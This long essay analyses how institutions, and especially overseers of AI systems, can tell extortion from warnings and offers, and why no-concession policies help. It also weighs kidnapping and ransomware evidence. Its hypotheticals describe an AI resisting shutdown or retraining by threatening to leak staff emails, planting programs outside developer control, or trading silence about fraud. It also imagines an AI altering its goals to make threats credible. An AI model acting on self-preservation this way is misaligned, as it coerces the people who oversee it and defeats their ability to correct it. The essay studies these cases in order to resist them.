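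These methods are better suited to AI systems than to the people who oversee them. A board cannot make itself fear platinum spheres, and an engineer threatened with the exposure of a secret cannot give the extortioner something harmless to threaten instead. But a developer could consider giving a surrogate goal to an AI system that controls something valuable and might itself become a target of extortion.

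### Who commits first

A public institution seems likely to lose a race against software to commit first. A regulator may publish a draft policy, invite comments and adopt it months later. An AI system could read the draft within seconds, and a human with damaging material on the officials could also read it. Either would then have months to commit to carrying out a threat if the regulator adopts the policy, which would put the officials in the position of the mayor on election night. A company's board has an advantage because it can adopt a policy privately and announce it once it is in force.

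But if "first" depends on what each side knows when it commits, a slow institution can still be first. A policy that has been public for years will probably be in new models' training data, so a model could know about the policy before it is able to commit to anything. An overseer therefore gains more by adopting a policy before a system exists than by reacting quickly once the system is running.

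Unlike a blackmailer's ordinary victim, overseers can also retrain an AI system or shut it down, which removes any commitment that exists only inside the system. To make a commitment they can't remove, the system has to put the threat out of their reach, for instance by leaving a program on somebody else's computer that will publish the secret unless it receives a signal. Restricting what a system can run outside the developer's control therefore makes it harder for the system to commit, as well as limiting the harm it can do.

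Unseen commitments are the most dangerous kind for both sides. The Center describes two AI systems that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, with a delay before either can check what the other has done. By the time they find out, both have committed. If an AI system sets up a threat that its overseers can't see, the threat can't dissuade them from adopting a no-concession policy. If they adopt one, the system carries out the threat and ruins an employee, and neither side gains anything.

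An institution might want to avoid this by making an exception for extortioners who can prove that they committed first. The Center explains why that is risky in a note on revocable commitments. If others can see that a party will back down when faced with an incompatible demand, they have a reason to make one. Extortioners would also learn from the exception exactly what proof to bring. A policy without the exception gives them no such reason, but the institution must accept that some employees will suffer harm that a payment could have prevented.

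## Telling extortion from warnings, offers and lawful pressure

An institution that refuses every demand backed by extortion has to decide which messages count as extortion. If it counts too many, it will ignore true warnings and turn down fair bargains, but if it counts too few, an extortioner can get around the policy by phrasing his threat as something else. The main difficulty is working out what the sender would otherwise have done.

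### Worse off than what?

Threats and offers have the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of "Your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a drug company selling a life-saving medicine. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969), which shaped most later work on the subject, distinguishes the two by comparing the outcome the listener likes less with the "normal or natural or expected course of events". People who keep their wallets do not normally get shot, so the robber is making a threat. A patient who keeps his money will die of a disease he already had, so the drug company is making an offer.

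But "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. Nozick imagined a slave owner who regularly beats a slave and one day proposes to spare him if he performs a task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, since the slave can only gain, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, which is no beatings at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

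The philosopher Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preference should matter only when the two baselines disagree. But if it always mattered, an electricity company that said it would cut off customers who did not pay would be threatening them, because they would rather have free electricity. Alan Wertheimer uses only the moral baseline, so he considers a proposal a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than he ought to be, which often means violating his rights. This gives sensible answers about the slave and the electricity bill, but people who disagree about rights will also disagree about what is a threat.

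The alternative baseline, what usually happens, has worse problems. *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a worse offer. This baseline also rewards persistence. If an AI system had disrupted a service every week for a year, its proposal to stop in return for a concession would count as an offer.

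### What the threatener would do otherwise

*Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts like Nozick's "coercee-focused" because they look at how the target's situation changes. People who discuss extortion in decision theory tend to look at the threatener instead. They count something as a threat if the threatener would do the harm only to influence the target. A lender who says she will repossess a house if the borrower stops paying is not making a threat in this sense. Repossession is how she gets her money back, so a borrower who refused to give in would lose the house.

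This counterfactual test suits the argument for refusing, because a known refusal can only prevent harm that depends on how the target is expected to respond. But the test is hard to state precisely. In *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a LessWrong post, Nesov (2010) starts by distinguishing blackmail, which leaves the target with only options worse than some default, from trade, which leaves him with better ones. Yet once somebody has made the demand, the default is no longer available, so it is unclear why a decision should depend on it. Nesov suspects that people just use the word "blackmail" for situations in which some part of their mind has already decided against cooperating. If so, the advice not to give in to blackmail relies on an unexplained intuition about what counts as blackmail.

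One commenter proposed asking what the other party would do if it did not think the target responded to incentives. Suppose a child is drowning in a pond and a bystander demands $1,000 to pull him out. The demand is blackmail if the bystander would otherwise have saved the child for free, and a trade if he cares nothing for the child. The commenter noted that this test gives people a reason to become callous so that their threats look like offers. Another reader objected that the idea of an agent that does not respond to incentives is too vague to reason with.

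A more practical reply was that a target wants threateners, but not traders, to pick someone else. A reputation for never agreeing to terms drives both away, which helps the target only with threateners. Paying blackmailers encourages them to look for more secrets, while paying traders encourages them to stock more goods. An institution can apply this distinction without settling what the default is, by asking whether it wants more proposals of the same kind.

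The counterfactual test, used alone, also makes haggling impossible. Suppose a seller would sell a lamp for any price over $10 and a buyer would pay up to $20. The seller says she will take no less than $15. If he offers $14, she would gain by accepting, so her only reason to refuse is to make him pay more. The test therefore counts her firm price as a threat, along with his reply that he will pay no more than $12. If neither ever gave in to threats, they would not trade, although any price between $10 and $20 would benefit both.

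*Blackmail* (Berman, 2011) raises the same problem for Scott Altman's theory, which compares a proposal with what the proposer would have done if unable to make it. A man clearing out his garage is about to take an old lawnmower to the dump when a collector walks by. He would have given it away if the law forbade him to sell it, but he asks for $100. The man is excused under Altman's theory if the lawnmower is unimportant to the collector, but Berman points out that it might be the last one the collector needs to complete his collection.

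The natural fix is to add a second condition, that the announced act would leave the target worse off than if the two parties had never dealt with each other. Publishing a man's secrets meets this condition, but refusing to sell him a lamp does not, because he goes home no worse off than if he had never seen it.

Even with this condition, the test is too broad. It would count a regulator's fine as extortion, because the regulator imposes it to make the company and others obey the rules, and the company would be better off if it had never dealt with the regulator. One of Nesov's commenters noticed that a definition of this type would make punishing someone for a crime blackmail, and another wondered whether he should stop obeying the law. The obvious answer is that a regulator is entitled to impose fines, but that brings back the moral baseline and its difficulty with secrets.

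### The blackmail paradox

If people are entitled to do something, they are usually entitled to say they will do it unless they get what they want. Blackmail is an exception. Someone who learns that a man is having an affair may lawfully tell the man's wife, and may lawfully ask the man for money. But threatening to tell her unless the man pays $10,000 is a crime. Legal philosophers have long argued about why.

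Berman reviews the main explanations of why blackmail is a crime. Some economists say that it is wasteful. A blackmailer might spend $200 digging up a secret and then collect $300 for keeping it hidden, which leaves society poorer. That does not explain why selling silence about a secret discovered by accident is also a crime. Richard Epstein argues that if blackmail were legal, firms would specialize in it, help their victims keep deceiving people, and drive some victims to steal. George Fletcher emphasizes that a blackmailer can always demand more, which gives him lasting power over the victim. James Lindgren says that the blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else, in this case the wife.

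Gorr argues that one of the two acts must be wrong. If the wife ought to know, it is wrong to sell silence, and if she ought not to, it is wrong to threaten to tell her. Berman adds that the proposal is evidence of what the blackmailer believes. Someone who had thought hard and concluded that the wife should know would be unlikely to offer to keep quiet for money. The blackmailer has therefore probably not satisfied himself that telling her is justified, so it would be wrong for him to tell her, even if another person could rightly do so. Westen (2012), in *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve*, also focuses on the blackmailer's purpose, but thinks that lawmakers who punish the hardest cases are misapplying an otherwise sound idea about motives.

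Some libertarians see no paradox in blackmail because they regard it as a voluntary sale that should be legal. *Libertarianism and the Paradox of Blackmail* (Dominiak and Wysocki, 2025) criticizes the theory of coercion behind that view.

An overseer has to decide whether to concede, regardless of what the criminal law should prohibit. The arguments about waste and lasting power mostly repeat the general case for refusing extortion. Lindgren and Gorr also ask whether the extortioner has the right to sell silence. If the secret is a fraud, its victims and the public have a claim to the information, so the overseer should not buy the extortioner's silence.

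Berman's approach is useful because it treats the demand itself as evidence. In one of his examples, someone threatens to reveal that a member of Congress is secretly gay unless he stops supporting anti-gay legislation. Revealing this might be justified as exposing hypocrisy, and he would be less of a hypocrite if he changed his position. Berman contrasts this with a threat to reveal that a rich man is gay unless he gives $1 million to Alzheimer's research, which has nothing to do with the secret.

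An overseer can ask whether the threatened act has its own purpose, and whether meeting the demand would serve that purpose. A fine for breaking a safety rule passes this test if the regulator demands that the company obey the rule, but not if an official demands a job for his nephew. A developer that threatens to sue unless a regulator withdraws a rule the developer honestly thinks is unlawful is offering to give up its own legal claim. A threat to publish an official's medical records would fail the test, because publishing them does nothing to settle whether the rule is lawful.

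### Five messages

Suppose a developer plans to shut down and retrain an AI system that handles a hospital's scheduling. The system also has access to staff emails and has found evidence of fraud at the company. It might send any of these messages.

| Message | Worse than what usually happens? | Worse than the target is owed? | Harm chosen only to move the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Shutting me down now will break the hospital's scheduling" | No, if true | No, if true | No, if true |
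| "I will publish your emails unless you stop" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "I will do no more of this work" | Yes | Only if the system owes the work | Only if it would otherwise carry on |
| "I will report this fraud to the regulator whatever you do" | Yes, but there is no demand | No | No |
| "I will report it unless you cancel my retraining" | Yes | No | Only if it would otherwise keep quiet |

The tests give the same result for the first two cases. The message about the hospital is a warning if the harm would follow from the shutdown itself, and staff who treated it as extortion could hurt patients. The warning is a reason to delay the shutdown until the hospital has a replacement, but not to cancel it. The threat to publish the emails is plainly extortion, because publishing them would have no purpose except to pressure the staff.

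The warning would become a threat if the system had made it true, for example by deleting the hospital's backup schedules. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a similar case from the philosopher David Zimmerman, in which an employer offers a destitute person on an island work for a pittance but has also prevented anyone from building a boat to leave. The work is better than nothing, but Zimmerman calls the offer coercive because it is worse than what the person could have had without the employer's interference. Overseers should likewise compare the shutdown with one in which the backups still existed.

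The tests give different results for the refusal to work. As worded, the message contains no demand, but suppose the staff understand that the system will start again if they drop the retraining. Nesov's readers discussed a similar case, a firefighters' strike in which the city and the union each accuse the other of endangering the public. The system is making a threat if judged by what usually happens, because the staff expect it to do the work. If judged by the moral baseline, the answer depends on whether an AI system owes anyone its work, which people are unlikely to agree on. A developer could reduce the uncertainty by stating in advance which tasks a system may decline.

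To apply the counterfactual test, overseers ask why the system is stopping. If it objects to the task and would decline it anyway, it is not extorting anyone, and the staff can give the task to someone else. If it has no objection and stops only to prevent its retraining, it is using the stoppage as leverage. An overseer can refuse the demand either way, but should not punish a sincere objection as if it were extortion.

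If an AI system says "I will report this fraud to the regulator whatever you do", the company has nothing to concede. Treating the statement as extortion might lead the company to punish an accurate report, so it should investigate the fraud instead. Staff should also avoid offering anything in return for silence. Berman notes that a shrewd blackmailer may only hint at a threat and wait for the victim to suggest a payment. If the system accepts such an offer, "whatever you do" was untrue, and the case becomes the same as the previous one.

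Suppose an AI system has evidence of a company's fraud and says, "I will report it unless you cancel my retraining." This raises the blackmail paradox again. The company has no right to have its fraud concealed, so by the moral baseline the statement is not a threat. By the counterfactual test, it is a threat if the system would otherwise have kept quiet. Developers might be able to check this by giving a copy of the system the same evidence and no opportunity to bargain, though the result would be unreliable if the copy recognized the test.

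The overseer can respond the same way whether or not the system would otherwise have reported the fraud. If it would have kept quiet, it is threatening the company, and if it would have reported the fraud, it is wrongly offering silence in exchange for cancelling the retraining. Cancelling the retraining would also do nothing about the fraud, whereas meeting a demand to stop the fraud and repay the victims would address it. Berman argues that the wrong in such cases lies in the silence being offered. American law rarely punishes people merely for failing to report a crime, but it treats demanding payment for not reporting one as blackmail.

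The overseer should refuse and report the fraud himself, which also removes the AI's leverage. Giving in would be a poor way to secure its silence anyway. Joseph Isenbergh, whose argument Berman discusses, observed that courts will not enforce a blackmailer's promise to keep quiet, but that criminalizing blackmail gives the blackmailer a reason to keep it, because talking could expose him to prosecution. An AI system that does not fear prosecution would not have that reason.

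### Threats in disguise

An extortioner who knows that an institution refuses threats but listens to warnings will try to disguise its threat as a warning. "If the shutdown goes ahead, I expect the engineer's emails to become public" has the same form as the message about the hospital. The staff need to ask who would publish the emails, and whether the emails would still be published if the system could do nothing from now on. They should also ask what the system has already set up, because a program that will release the emails automatically is still the system's threat, even though it no longer needs the system's help.

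One of Nesov's commenters described another way to disguise extortion. The extortioner says he has discovered someone else's plan to hurt the target and could prevent it, but that doing so is expensive and he has other uses for his money. A real bodyguard could say much the same. The commenter thought most people would recognize this as probable blackmail, which pushes extortioners toward subtler versions. The target can ask for details of the plan to take to the police or use to buy protection elsewhere. Someone who wants to prevent the harm has less reason to withhold those details than someone who controls it.

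A threatener can also pretend to want the harmful thing for its own sake. Nozick imagined a neighbor who plans to put up a structure on his land only to sell his agreement not to build it. Berman suggests looking at the price. If a neighbor proposes to build a wind turbine and asks for roughly what it would save her in energy costs in return for not building it, there is little reason to doubt that she wants it. If she proposes an ugly sculpture, her motive is more suspect, although she may simply like it.

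An AI system could make the pretense real by changing its own goals. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an advanced AI might do this to make its threats credible. For instance, it could come to value revenge even when revenge sets back its other goals, and let its opponent see the change. It would then carry out the harm for its own satisfaction, so a counterfactual test based on its new goals would no longer detect a threat.

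The test therefore has to cover whether the system adopted those goals because it expected people to give in. Miller and his coauthors note that changing its goals helps the system only if others can at least partly observe the change. Overseers thus have reason to be suspicious of a system that makes an effort to show them how much it would enjoy carrying out a threat.

Finally, the demand may arrive through a messenger with no authority to negotiate, such as an AI agent that relays messages for its operator or for another system. A known refusal can still discourage the sender, so the overseer should judge the demand as if the sender had made it directly.

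When the staff cannot tell what kind of message they have received, they can begin with steps that make sense whatever the message turns out to be and that do not give the sender what it asked for. For example, they can arrange a backup for the hospital and tell the engineer that his emails may become public.

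## What no-concession policies did against kidnappers and ransomware gangs

Since 1973 the United States has refused to make concessions to terrorists who hold hostages, yet terrorists have kept seizing Americans. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal an organization's data and demand money, now list more victims than ever, although most victims refuse to pay. Refusing may still have prevented some kidnappings and attacks, and researchers have tried to estimate how many.

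### An answer at a press conference

Jenkins (2018) recounts in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* that the American policy was improvised at first. When guerrillas kidnapped the US ambassador to Brazil in 1969, the United States held that the host country was responsible for getting him back, and Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange. Guatemala, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico later released prisoners for other American diplomats, with tacit US approval. In 1970 Uruguay refused to exchange prisoners for Dan Mitrione, a kidnapped American official, and the United States considered paying a ransom disguised as a reward for information. His captors killed him ten days after the kidnapping.

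In March 1973 members of Black September, a Palestinian group, took two American diplomats hostage in Khartoum, Sudan. Their demands included the release of Sirhan Sirhan, Senator Robert Kennedy's assassin. The United States was willing to talk and sent a senior State Department official to Khartoum. But when reporters asked President Nixon about Sirhan at a press conference, he said of giving in to blackmail, "we cannot do so and we will not do so." The hostage-takers heard this on the news. Hours later they murdered the two Americans and a Belgian official.

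According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), an earlier article by Jenkins, this answer to one question became the general policy. It came too late to deter anyone in Khartoum. US officials originally wanted mainly to keep host governments from leaving them to deal with the kidnappers. Deterrence became the main justification later, and more recently officials have emphasized keeping money away from terrorist groups. The kidnappers of the journalist James Foley, whom ISIS murdered in 2014, reportedly wanted $132 million, more than 200 times what the September 11 attacks cost al-Qaeda.

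The policy has always had gaps. It binds only the U.S. government, which discourages families and employers from paying ransoms abroad but does not stop them. The government also exchanges prisoners with enemies in wartime, and it has let other countries make concessions for American hostages. After terrorists hijacked an American airliner in 1985, Israel released some prisoners during the negotiations, calling the release unrelated, and freed 700 more after the hostages were released. The Reagan administration broke the policy outright by secretly selling arms to Iran in exchange for hostages held in Lebanon. During the sales, the captors seized more people, which gave them a reserve of hostages to trade.

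Jenkins doubts that terrorists understand these distinctions. Even a kidnapper who understands them knows only that one of several possible payers has promised not to pay.

### Did refusing prevent kidnappings?

In 2012 David Cohen, a US Treasury official, said in a speech that hostage-takers appeared to avoid Americans and Britons, almost certainly because they knew they would not get a ransom. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, tested this idea by comparing three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, which both advertise that they refuse to pay; the rest of the European Union; and ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Eight of those ten are also EU members, so the last two groups largely overlap.

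Jenkins reports how often kidnappers obtained concessions for hostages from each group.

| Nationality of the hostages | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| Other EU countries | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The figures for the United States probably include concessions by other governments and the Reagan administration's secret ones. Even after 2001, kidnappers got something in about one in ten cases involving Americans, compared with about one in four involving citizens of countries that reportedly pay. The study therefore compares governments that concede less often with those that concede more often, and it cannot show what would happen if a government never conceded.

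Brandt and his coauthors used a Bayesian Poisson changepoint model, which treats the number of kidnappings in each period as varying randomly around an underlying rate and estimates when that rate shifted and by how much. They then examined how the rate responded when kidnappers obtained concessions. In 2001–2013, concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over 1978–2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

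According to the study, the United States and the United Kingdom avoided an 87% increase in the median rate of kidnappings by refusing concessions. This estimate compares the actual rate with what it would have been if the two governments had not refused, so it does not show that kidnappings of Americans and Britons fell.

By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The study uses a database that New America, a think tank, compiled from public sources, covering 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups had taken hostage abroad since 2001. The table gives the study's totals for the four countries with the most hostages, along with a rough rate based on their 2010 populations.

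| Country | Usual policy | Hostages since 2001 | Hostages per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Refuses | 225 | 0.7 |
| Italy | Reportedly pays | 148 | 2.5 |
| France | Reportedly pays | 143 | 2.2 |
| United Kingdom | Refuses | 137 | 2.2 |

A comparison of Britain and France casts doubt on whether the Americans' low rate supports refusing. The two countries have similar populations and opposite policies, and they lost almost the same number of people. Population is a poor guide to risk, however. A better comparison would use the number of each country's citizens who were living or traveling in dangerous places, but that number is hard to establish.

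Jenkins also finds little evidence of deterrence. RAND's research in the 1970s found hardly any correlation between how governments negotiated and whether kidnappings continued. The University of Maryland's Global Terrorism Database lists 78 kidnappings of Americans in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (excluding 1993, for which data are missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. These changes mostly follow conflicts in particular countries, such as Lebanon in the 1980s and Colombia in the 1990s, and show no clear effect of Nixon's announcement.

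### Why the studies disagree

The two studies may both be right, because they compare different things. New America compares the totals for different countries, while Brandt and his coauthors follow each group of countries over time. Suppose a French ransom encourages kidnappers to take more Westerners, and they seize whoever is within reach. Kidnappings would then rise after each payment, as Brandt and his coauthors found, but the French would not make up a larger share of the victims. In a 2015 study that Jenkins summarizes, Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center found little sign that jihadist groups singled out particular nationalities. They thought ransoms might lead groups to expand their operations.

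If that is how kidnappers behave, a government that refuses to pay protects its own citizens only a little, and a government that pays puts everyone at greater risk. This can't be the whole explanation, since Brandt and his coauthors conclude that the American and British policies benefited those countries' own citizens. But it would explain why a strong effect over time is hard to see when comparing countries.

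The studies also count different events. The Global Terrorism Database has 94 kidnappings of Americans from 2000 to 2016, while New America has 225 for almost the same years. New America includes hostages taken by pirates, who want money and have little interest in policy. Single incidents can distort the totals. In Loertscher and Milton's data, one group seized 22 Italians in Niger at once, and two incidents account for 77 Turkish hostages.

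Researchers can't be sure they have classified any case correctly, because ransoms can be paid secretly. In 2014 al-Qaeda's affiliate in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis after negotiations by Qatar, and everyone involved denied that there had been a ransom. European governments have denied many payments that journalists reported. If researchers record a secret payment as a refusal, they will underestimate how often kidnappers succeed. Some terrorists have assumed that a rescue or an escape was a disguised deal, so a government can keep its promise not to pay and still fail to convince the people it wants to deter.

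Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A group that is growing stronger may both win more concessions and take more hostages, so the concessions could seem to cause an increase that would have happened anyway. Jenkins calls the findings of Brandt and his coauthors robust but thinks other circumstances need closer study.

Finally, many kidnappers can get what they want even if the government refuses to concede. Hostages bring publicity and status, and they can shield a group from bombing. Some terrorists make demands they expect the government to reject, so that they can blame it when they kill the hostage. Others don't care which government refuses because they expect someone else to pay. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans in the Global Terrorism Database, and Jenkins thinks most were criminal gangs after cash. None of these cases meets the condition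 in Lapan and Sandler's model that terrorists gain only from concessions.

The evidence that giving in encourages kidnappers is stronger than the evidence that refusing deters them, though Jenkins admits to being "on soft ground" here. After Brazil freed 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador, guerrillas there kidnapped more diplomats. They won the release of 40 prisoners for the German ambassador in June 1970 and 70 for the Swiss ambassador some months later. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to make concessions.

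In both countries, kidnappings declined only when the authorities suppressed the groups responsible, often brutally. Jenkins considers the fate of the kidnappers the most important factor. Families in the United States routinely pay ransoms to ordinary criminals, but kidnapping for ransom is uncommon there because police usually catch the kidnappers and courts punish them severely.

### What refusal cost the captives

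The evidence is much clearer about what happens to hostages after capture. Americans made up about a fifth of the hostages in New America's database but 41 of the 90 who were murdered, and another 14 were British. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than the United Kingdom, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. In Syria, ISIS held four Americans, all of whom died, and 16 continental Europeans, 14 of whom went home.

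Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. If policy explained the whole difference, refusing would lead to more deaths than conceding, even on the most favorable estimate of how many kidnappings refusal prevents. Of 100 American hostages held under a policy of refusal, 47 would be killed. If concessions led to 87% more kidnappings, about 22 of the 187 hostages would be killed at the lower rate. Concessions would have to lead to nearly four times as many kidnappings before as many hostages died.

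This calculation makes paying look better than it is. Jihadists have other reasons to kill Americans, including revenge for wars and bombing, and the calculation leaves out the people a group kills using the ransom money. But hostility cannot fully explain the killings of Americans, because France has a similar reputation among these groups, as Loertscher and Milton point out, and the groups release French citizens far more often.

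France also offers a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010, a raid to rescue the aid worker Michel Germaneau failed. President Sarkozy called it a turning point, after which France meant to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. Twelve of the 16 French deaths in New America's database came after that raid. At least five of the twelve, including Germaneau's, resulted from rescue attempts or from reprisals for attempted or threatened ones. The deaths are therefore as much evidence of the danger of raids as of the danger of refusing to pay, and France did not stop paying altogether.

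### Laws that take the choice away

A government's refusal achieves little if others keep paying. When Argentina's government refused to deal with kidnappers in the 1970s, the guerrillas turned to corporations. They first demanded food for the poor and later cash, and their demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Guerrillas in neighboring Uruguay needed about 30 bank robberies to raise $1 million, while the Argentine groups could get more than that from one kidnapping. The Argentine groups stopped only when a campaign of repression destroyed them, and that campaign also killed and terrorized many other people.

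Some governments have tried to stop private parties from paying ransoms. In 1991 Italy passed a law that freezes the assets of a kidnap victim's family, so that relatives cannot pay even if they want to. In principle this is stronger than a pledge not to pay, because it doesn't depend on the family's resolve. Jenkins says that Italy and Colombia banned ransom payments for a time with little apparent effect, but he gives no figures. He expects such bans to drive negotiations underground and make criminals of people trying to save their relatives.

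An asset freeze also gives relatives a reason not to report the kidnapping, since the authorities can freeze their assets only if they know about it. A kidnapper who expects the relatives not to report it has no reason to believe that they can't pay.

Public bodies are easier to hold to a ban on ransom payments than families because their spending leaves records. In November 2021 North Carolina became the first American state to forbid its agencies, local governments, public schools and universities to pay ransomware gangs or communicate with them. Florida banned payments by state agencies, counties and municipalities in 2022, though the ban left out educational institutions, according to StateScoop. By 2024 Tennessee had also restricted payments, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2024).

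A sponsor of North Carolina's ban on ransomware payments said it was meant to "take a target off of North Carolina's back". Government Technology's *Experts Remain Divided on N.C. Ransomware Payment Ban* (2022) reports that gangs attacked ten public bodies in the state in the first half of 2022, and that none paid. Attacks on public bodies were up from 2021 but below the 2020 peak of 17. If those figures count the same kind of incident, ten in six months is a faster pace than 17 in a year.

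That was too early to judge the law, as the state's chief information officer said at the time. Nobody appears to have published a later study of whether attacks on the bodies it covers fell. The law may have stopped payments, but whether it deterred attackers is unknown.

There are good reasons to expect state bans to have little effect. Many attackers send malicious links indiscriminately and may know nothing about state law. Allan Liska, a ransomware analyst quoted in The Record's *An inside look into states' efforts to ban gov't ransomware payments* (2022), found that state bodies were already among the victims least likely to pay, so a ban could not reduce their payments much further. Jen Ellis, who co-chairs the Ransomware Task Force, a group of government and industry experts, thinks isolated state bans are unlikely to matter much and that a national ban on all payments would reach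 further, according to Government Technology's *Banning Ransomware Payments Brings New Challenges*.

Some people doubt that the bans would hold. Ron Pierce, who runs an IT consulting firm in North Carolina, predicted that officials would quickly break the law if an attack stopped a 911 center from answering calls. A Pennsylvania bill would have lifted its ban whenever the governor declared a disaster, which would have given attackers a reason to cause one.

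Another analyst, Brett Callow, argued that gangs have an interest in attacking states with bans, since more states would adopt bans if the attacks stopped. This resembles Baumann's warning that threateners may punish a target for committing to refuse. The argument is less convincing for ransomware because a gang that attacks a nonpaying school spends its own effort for no ransom, while all gangs benefit if the attack discourages new bans. That benefit is also spread across many gangs. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports that 117 groups claimed victims in the third quarter of 2026, and that the ten most active accounted for less than half of those victims.

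The United Kingdom plans a much larger test. Government departments there already may not pay ransoms, and in January 2025 the Home Office proposed extending the ban to the whole public sector and to critical national infrastructure, such as power stations and transport hubs. The Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* also considered banning all payments, but on December 3, 2026, the government confirmed the narrower ban. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world* (2026), the ban will cover schools, councils, hospitals and infrastructure providers, and ministers will put it into law through the National Security Bill. It is not yet in force, so there are no results to report.

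Under the plan, the government will tell infrastructure providers that the ban applies to them but won't publish a full list, for security reasons. That leaves open why gangs would hold back if they don't know which companies the ban covers, a question that officials left unanswered, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). Attackers can easily recognize a hospital or a school, but a less obvious infrastructure company will look like any other business, so they will guess how likely it is to pay from how often businesses in general pay.

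The government has also dropped, or at least stopped mentioning, an earlier plan to make other victims notify officials before paying. Medium and large organizations will have to report attacks but will disclose payments only after making them.

### Fewer payments and more attacks

There is more data on voluntary refusal than on the bans. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28% in 2025, but the number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by half. Its figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) cites a report by the telecoms company Verizon, which found that 69% of ransomware victims refused to pay.

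Figures for the third quarter of 2026 are lower still. GuidePoint, a security firm that negotiates for victims, found that just under 21% of its clients paid, down from 50% a year earlier, although that was only about six clients out of 29 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Coveware, which also handles such cases for victims, reports in *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) that nearly 80% of incidents ended without a payment. None of these samples is representative, but together they suggest that between a fifth and a third of victims now pay.

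Attacks reached a record in the same quarter. Check Point, another security firm, counted 2,830 victims on the websites where gangs post stolen data. Coker (2026), in *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*, reports that the research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed attacks, with significant increases in education and healthcare. These totals somewhat exaggerate the trend because gangs post data mainly to punish or pressure victims who haven't paid. When more victims refuse, the lists grow even if the number of attacks stays the same.

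Refusal has still made each attack less profitable. Chainalysis traced about $892 million in payments for 2024 and expects its total for 2025 to reach about $900 million. Claimed attacks rose by half over the same period, so the average gain per attack fell by about a third. In GuidePoint's cases, the average payment by clients who paid rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but so few paid that the average across all clients fell from $120,000 to about $66,000.

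A gang that spends much less than $66,000 on an attack has no reason to stop. Gangs lose little when a target refuses, because publishing stolen data costs them almost nothing and they can rent the software and buy access to victims' networks from other criminals. The earlier extortioner also lost little from refusals, since he needed only about one target in twenty to pay.

An extortion campaign can be profitable even if very few victims pay. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how CL0P bought a way into a widely used file-transfer product in 2021, reportedly for a few hundred thousand dollars. The gang stole data from more than 100 organizations, and Coveware estimates that nearly a quarter of them paid, probably bringing in tens of millions of dollars. On those figures, one or two payments might have covered the purchase.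 Later campaigns of the same kind were less effective, but CL0P still ran its fifth in late 2025.

Victims have become more willing to refuse partly because refusing now does them less harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force at 5 Years* lists usable backups among the reasons. An organization that can restore its own files has to worry only about exposure, and many have learned that paying does not prevent it. Internal chats leaked in 2026 from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data without locking it, identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret. Liska describes how a gang could even use a secret payment to extort another, by threatening to reveal that a school had paid illegally.

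Extortioners have adapted too. Coveware warns senior partners at law firms that several groups are studying their profiles on company websites and contacting them directly, to trick one person into giving them access to the firm's data. It also expects some groups to return to attacks that disrupt a victim's operations, because threats to publish data now bring in so little. If they do, wider refusal to pay will have led some gangs to look for a more damaging threat rather than give up extortion.

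### What carries over to overseers of AI

An AI system that threatens its overseers has fewer possible targets than a kidnapper or ransomware gang. A kidnapper who expects no ransom for an American can take a Spaniard instead, and a gang can attack another company. A system trying to get its shutdown cancelled has to threaten the people who control it, because only they can cancel it. It could still threaten them one at a time, as ransomware groups do with the partners of a law firm. The organization's refusal therefore has to cover everyone who could grant the demand, including contractors.

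Kidnappers and ransomware gangs often choose targets opportunistically, without knowing their policies, which weakens the deterrent effect of refusing to concede. But a model that has read an engineer's email can identify him and his employer, and it could look up the employer's policy.

Outsiders who threaten an overseer are more like ransomware gangs. Criminals who want a model's weights can cheaply approach many employees at several developers, and the ransomware figures suggest they would keep trying even if most refused.

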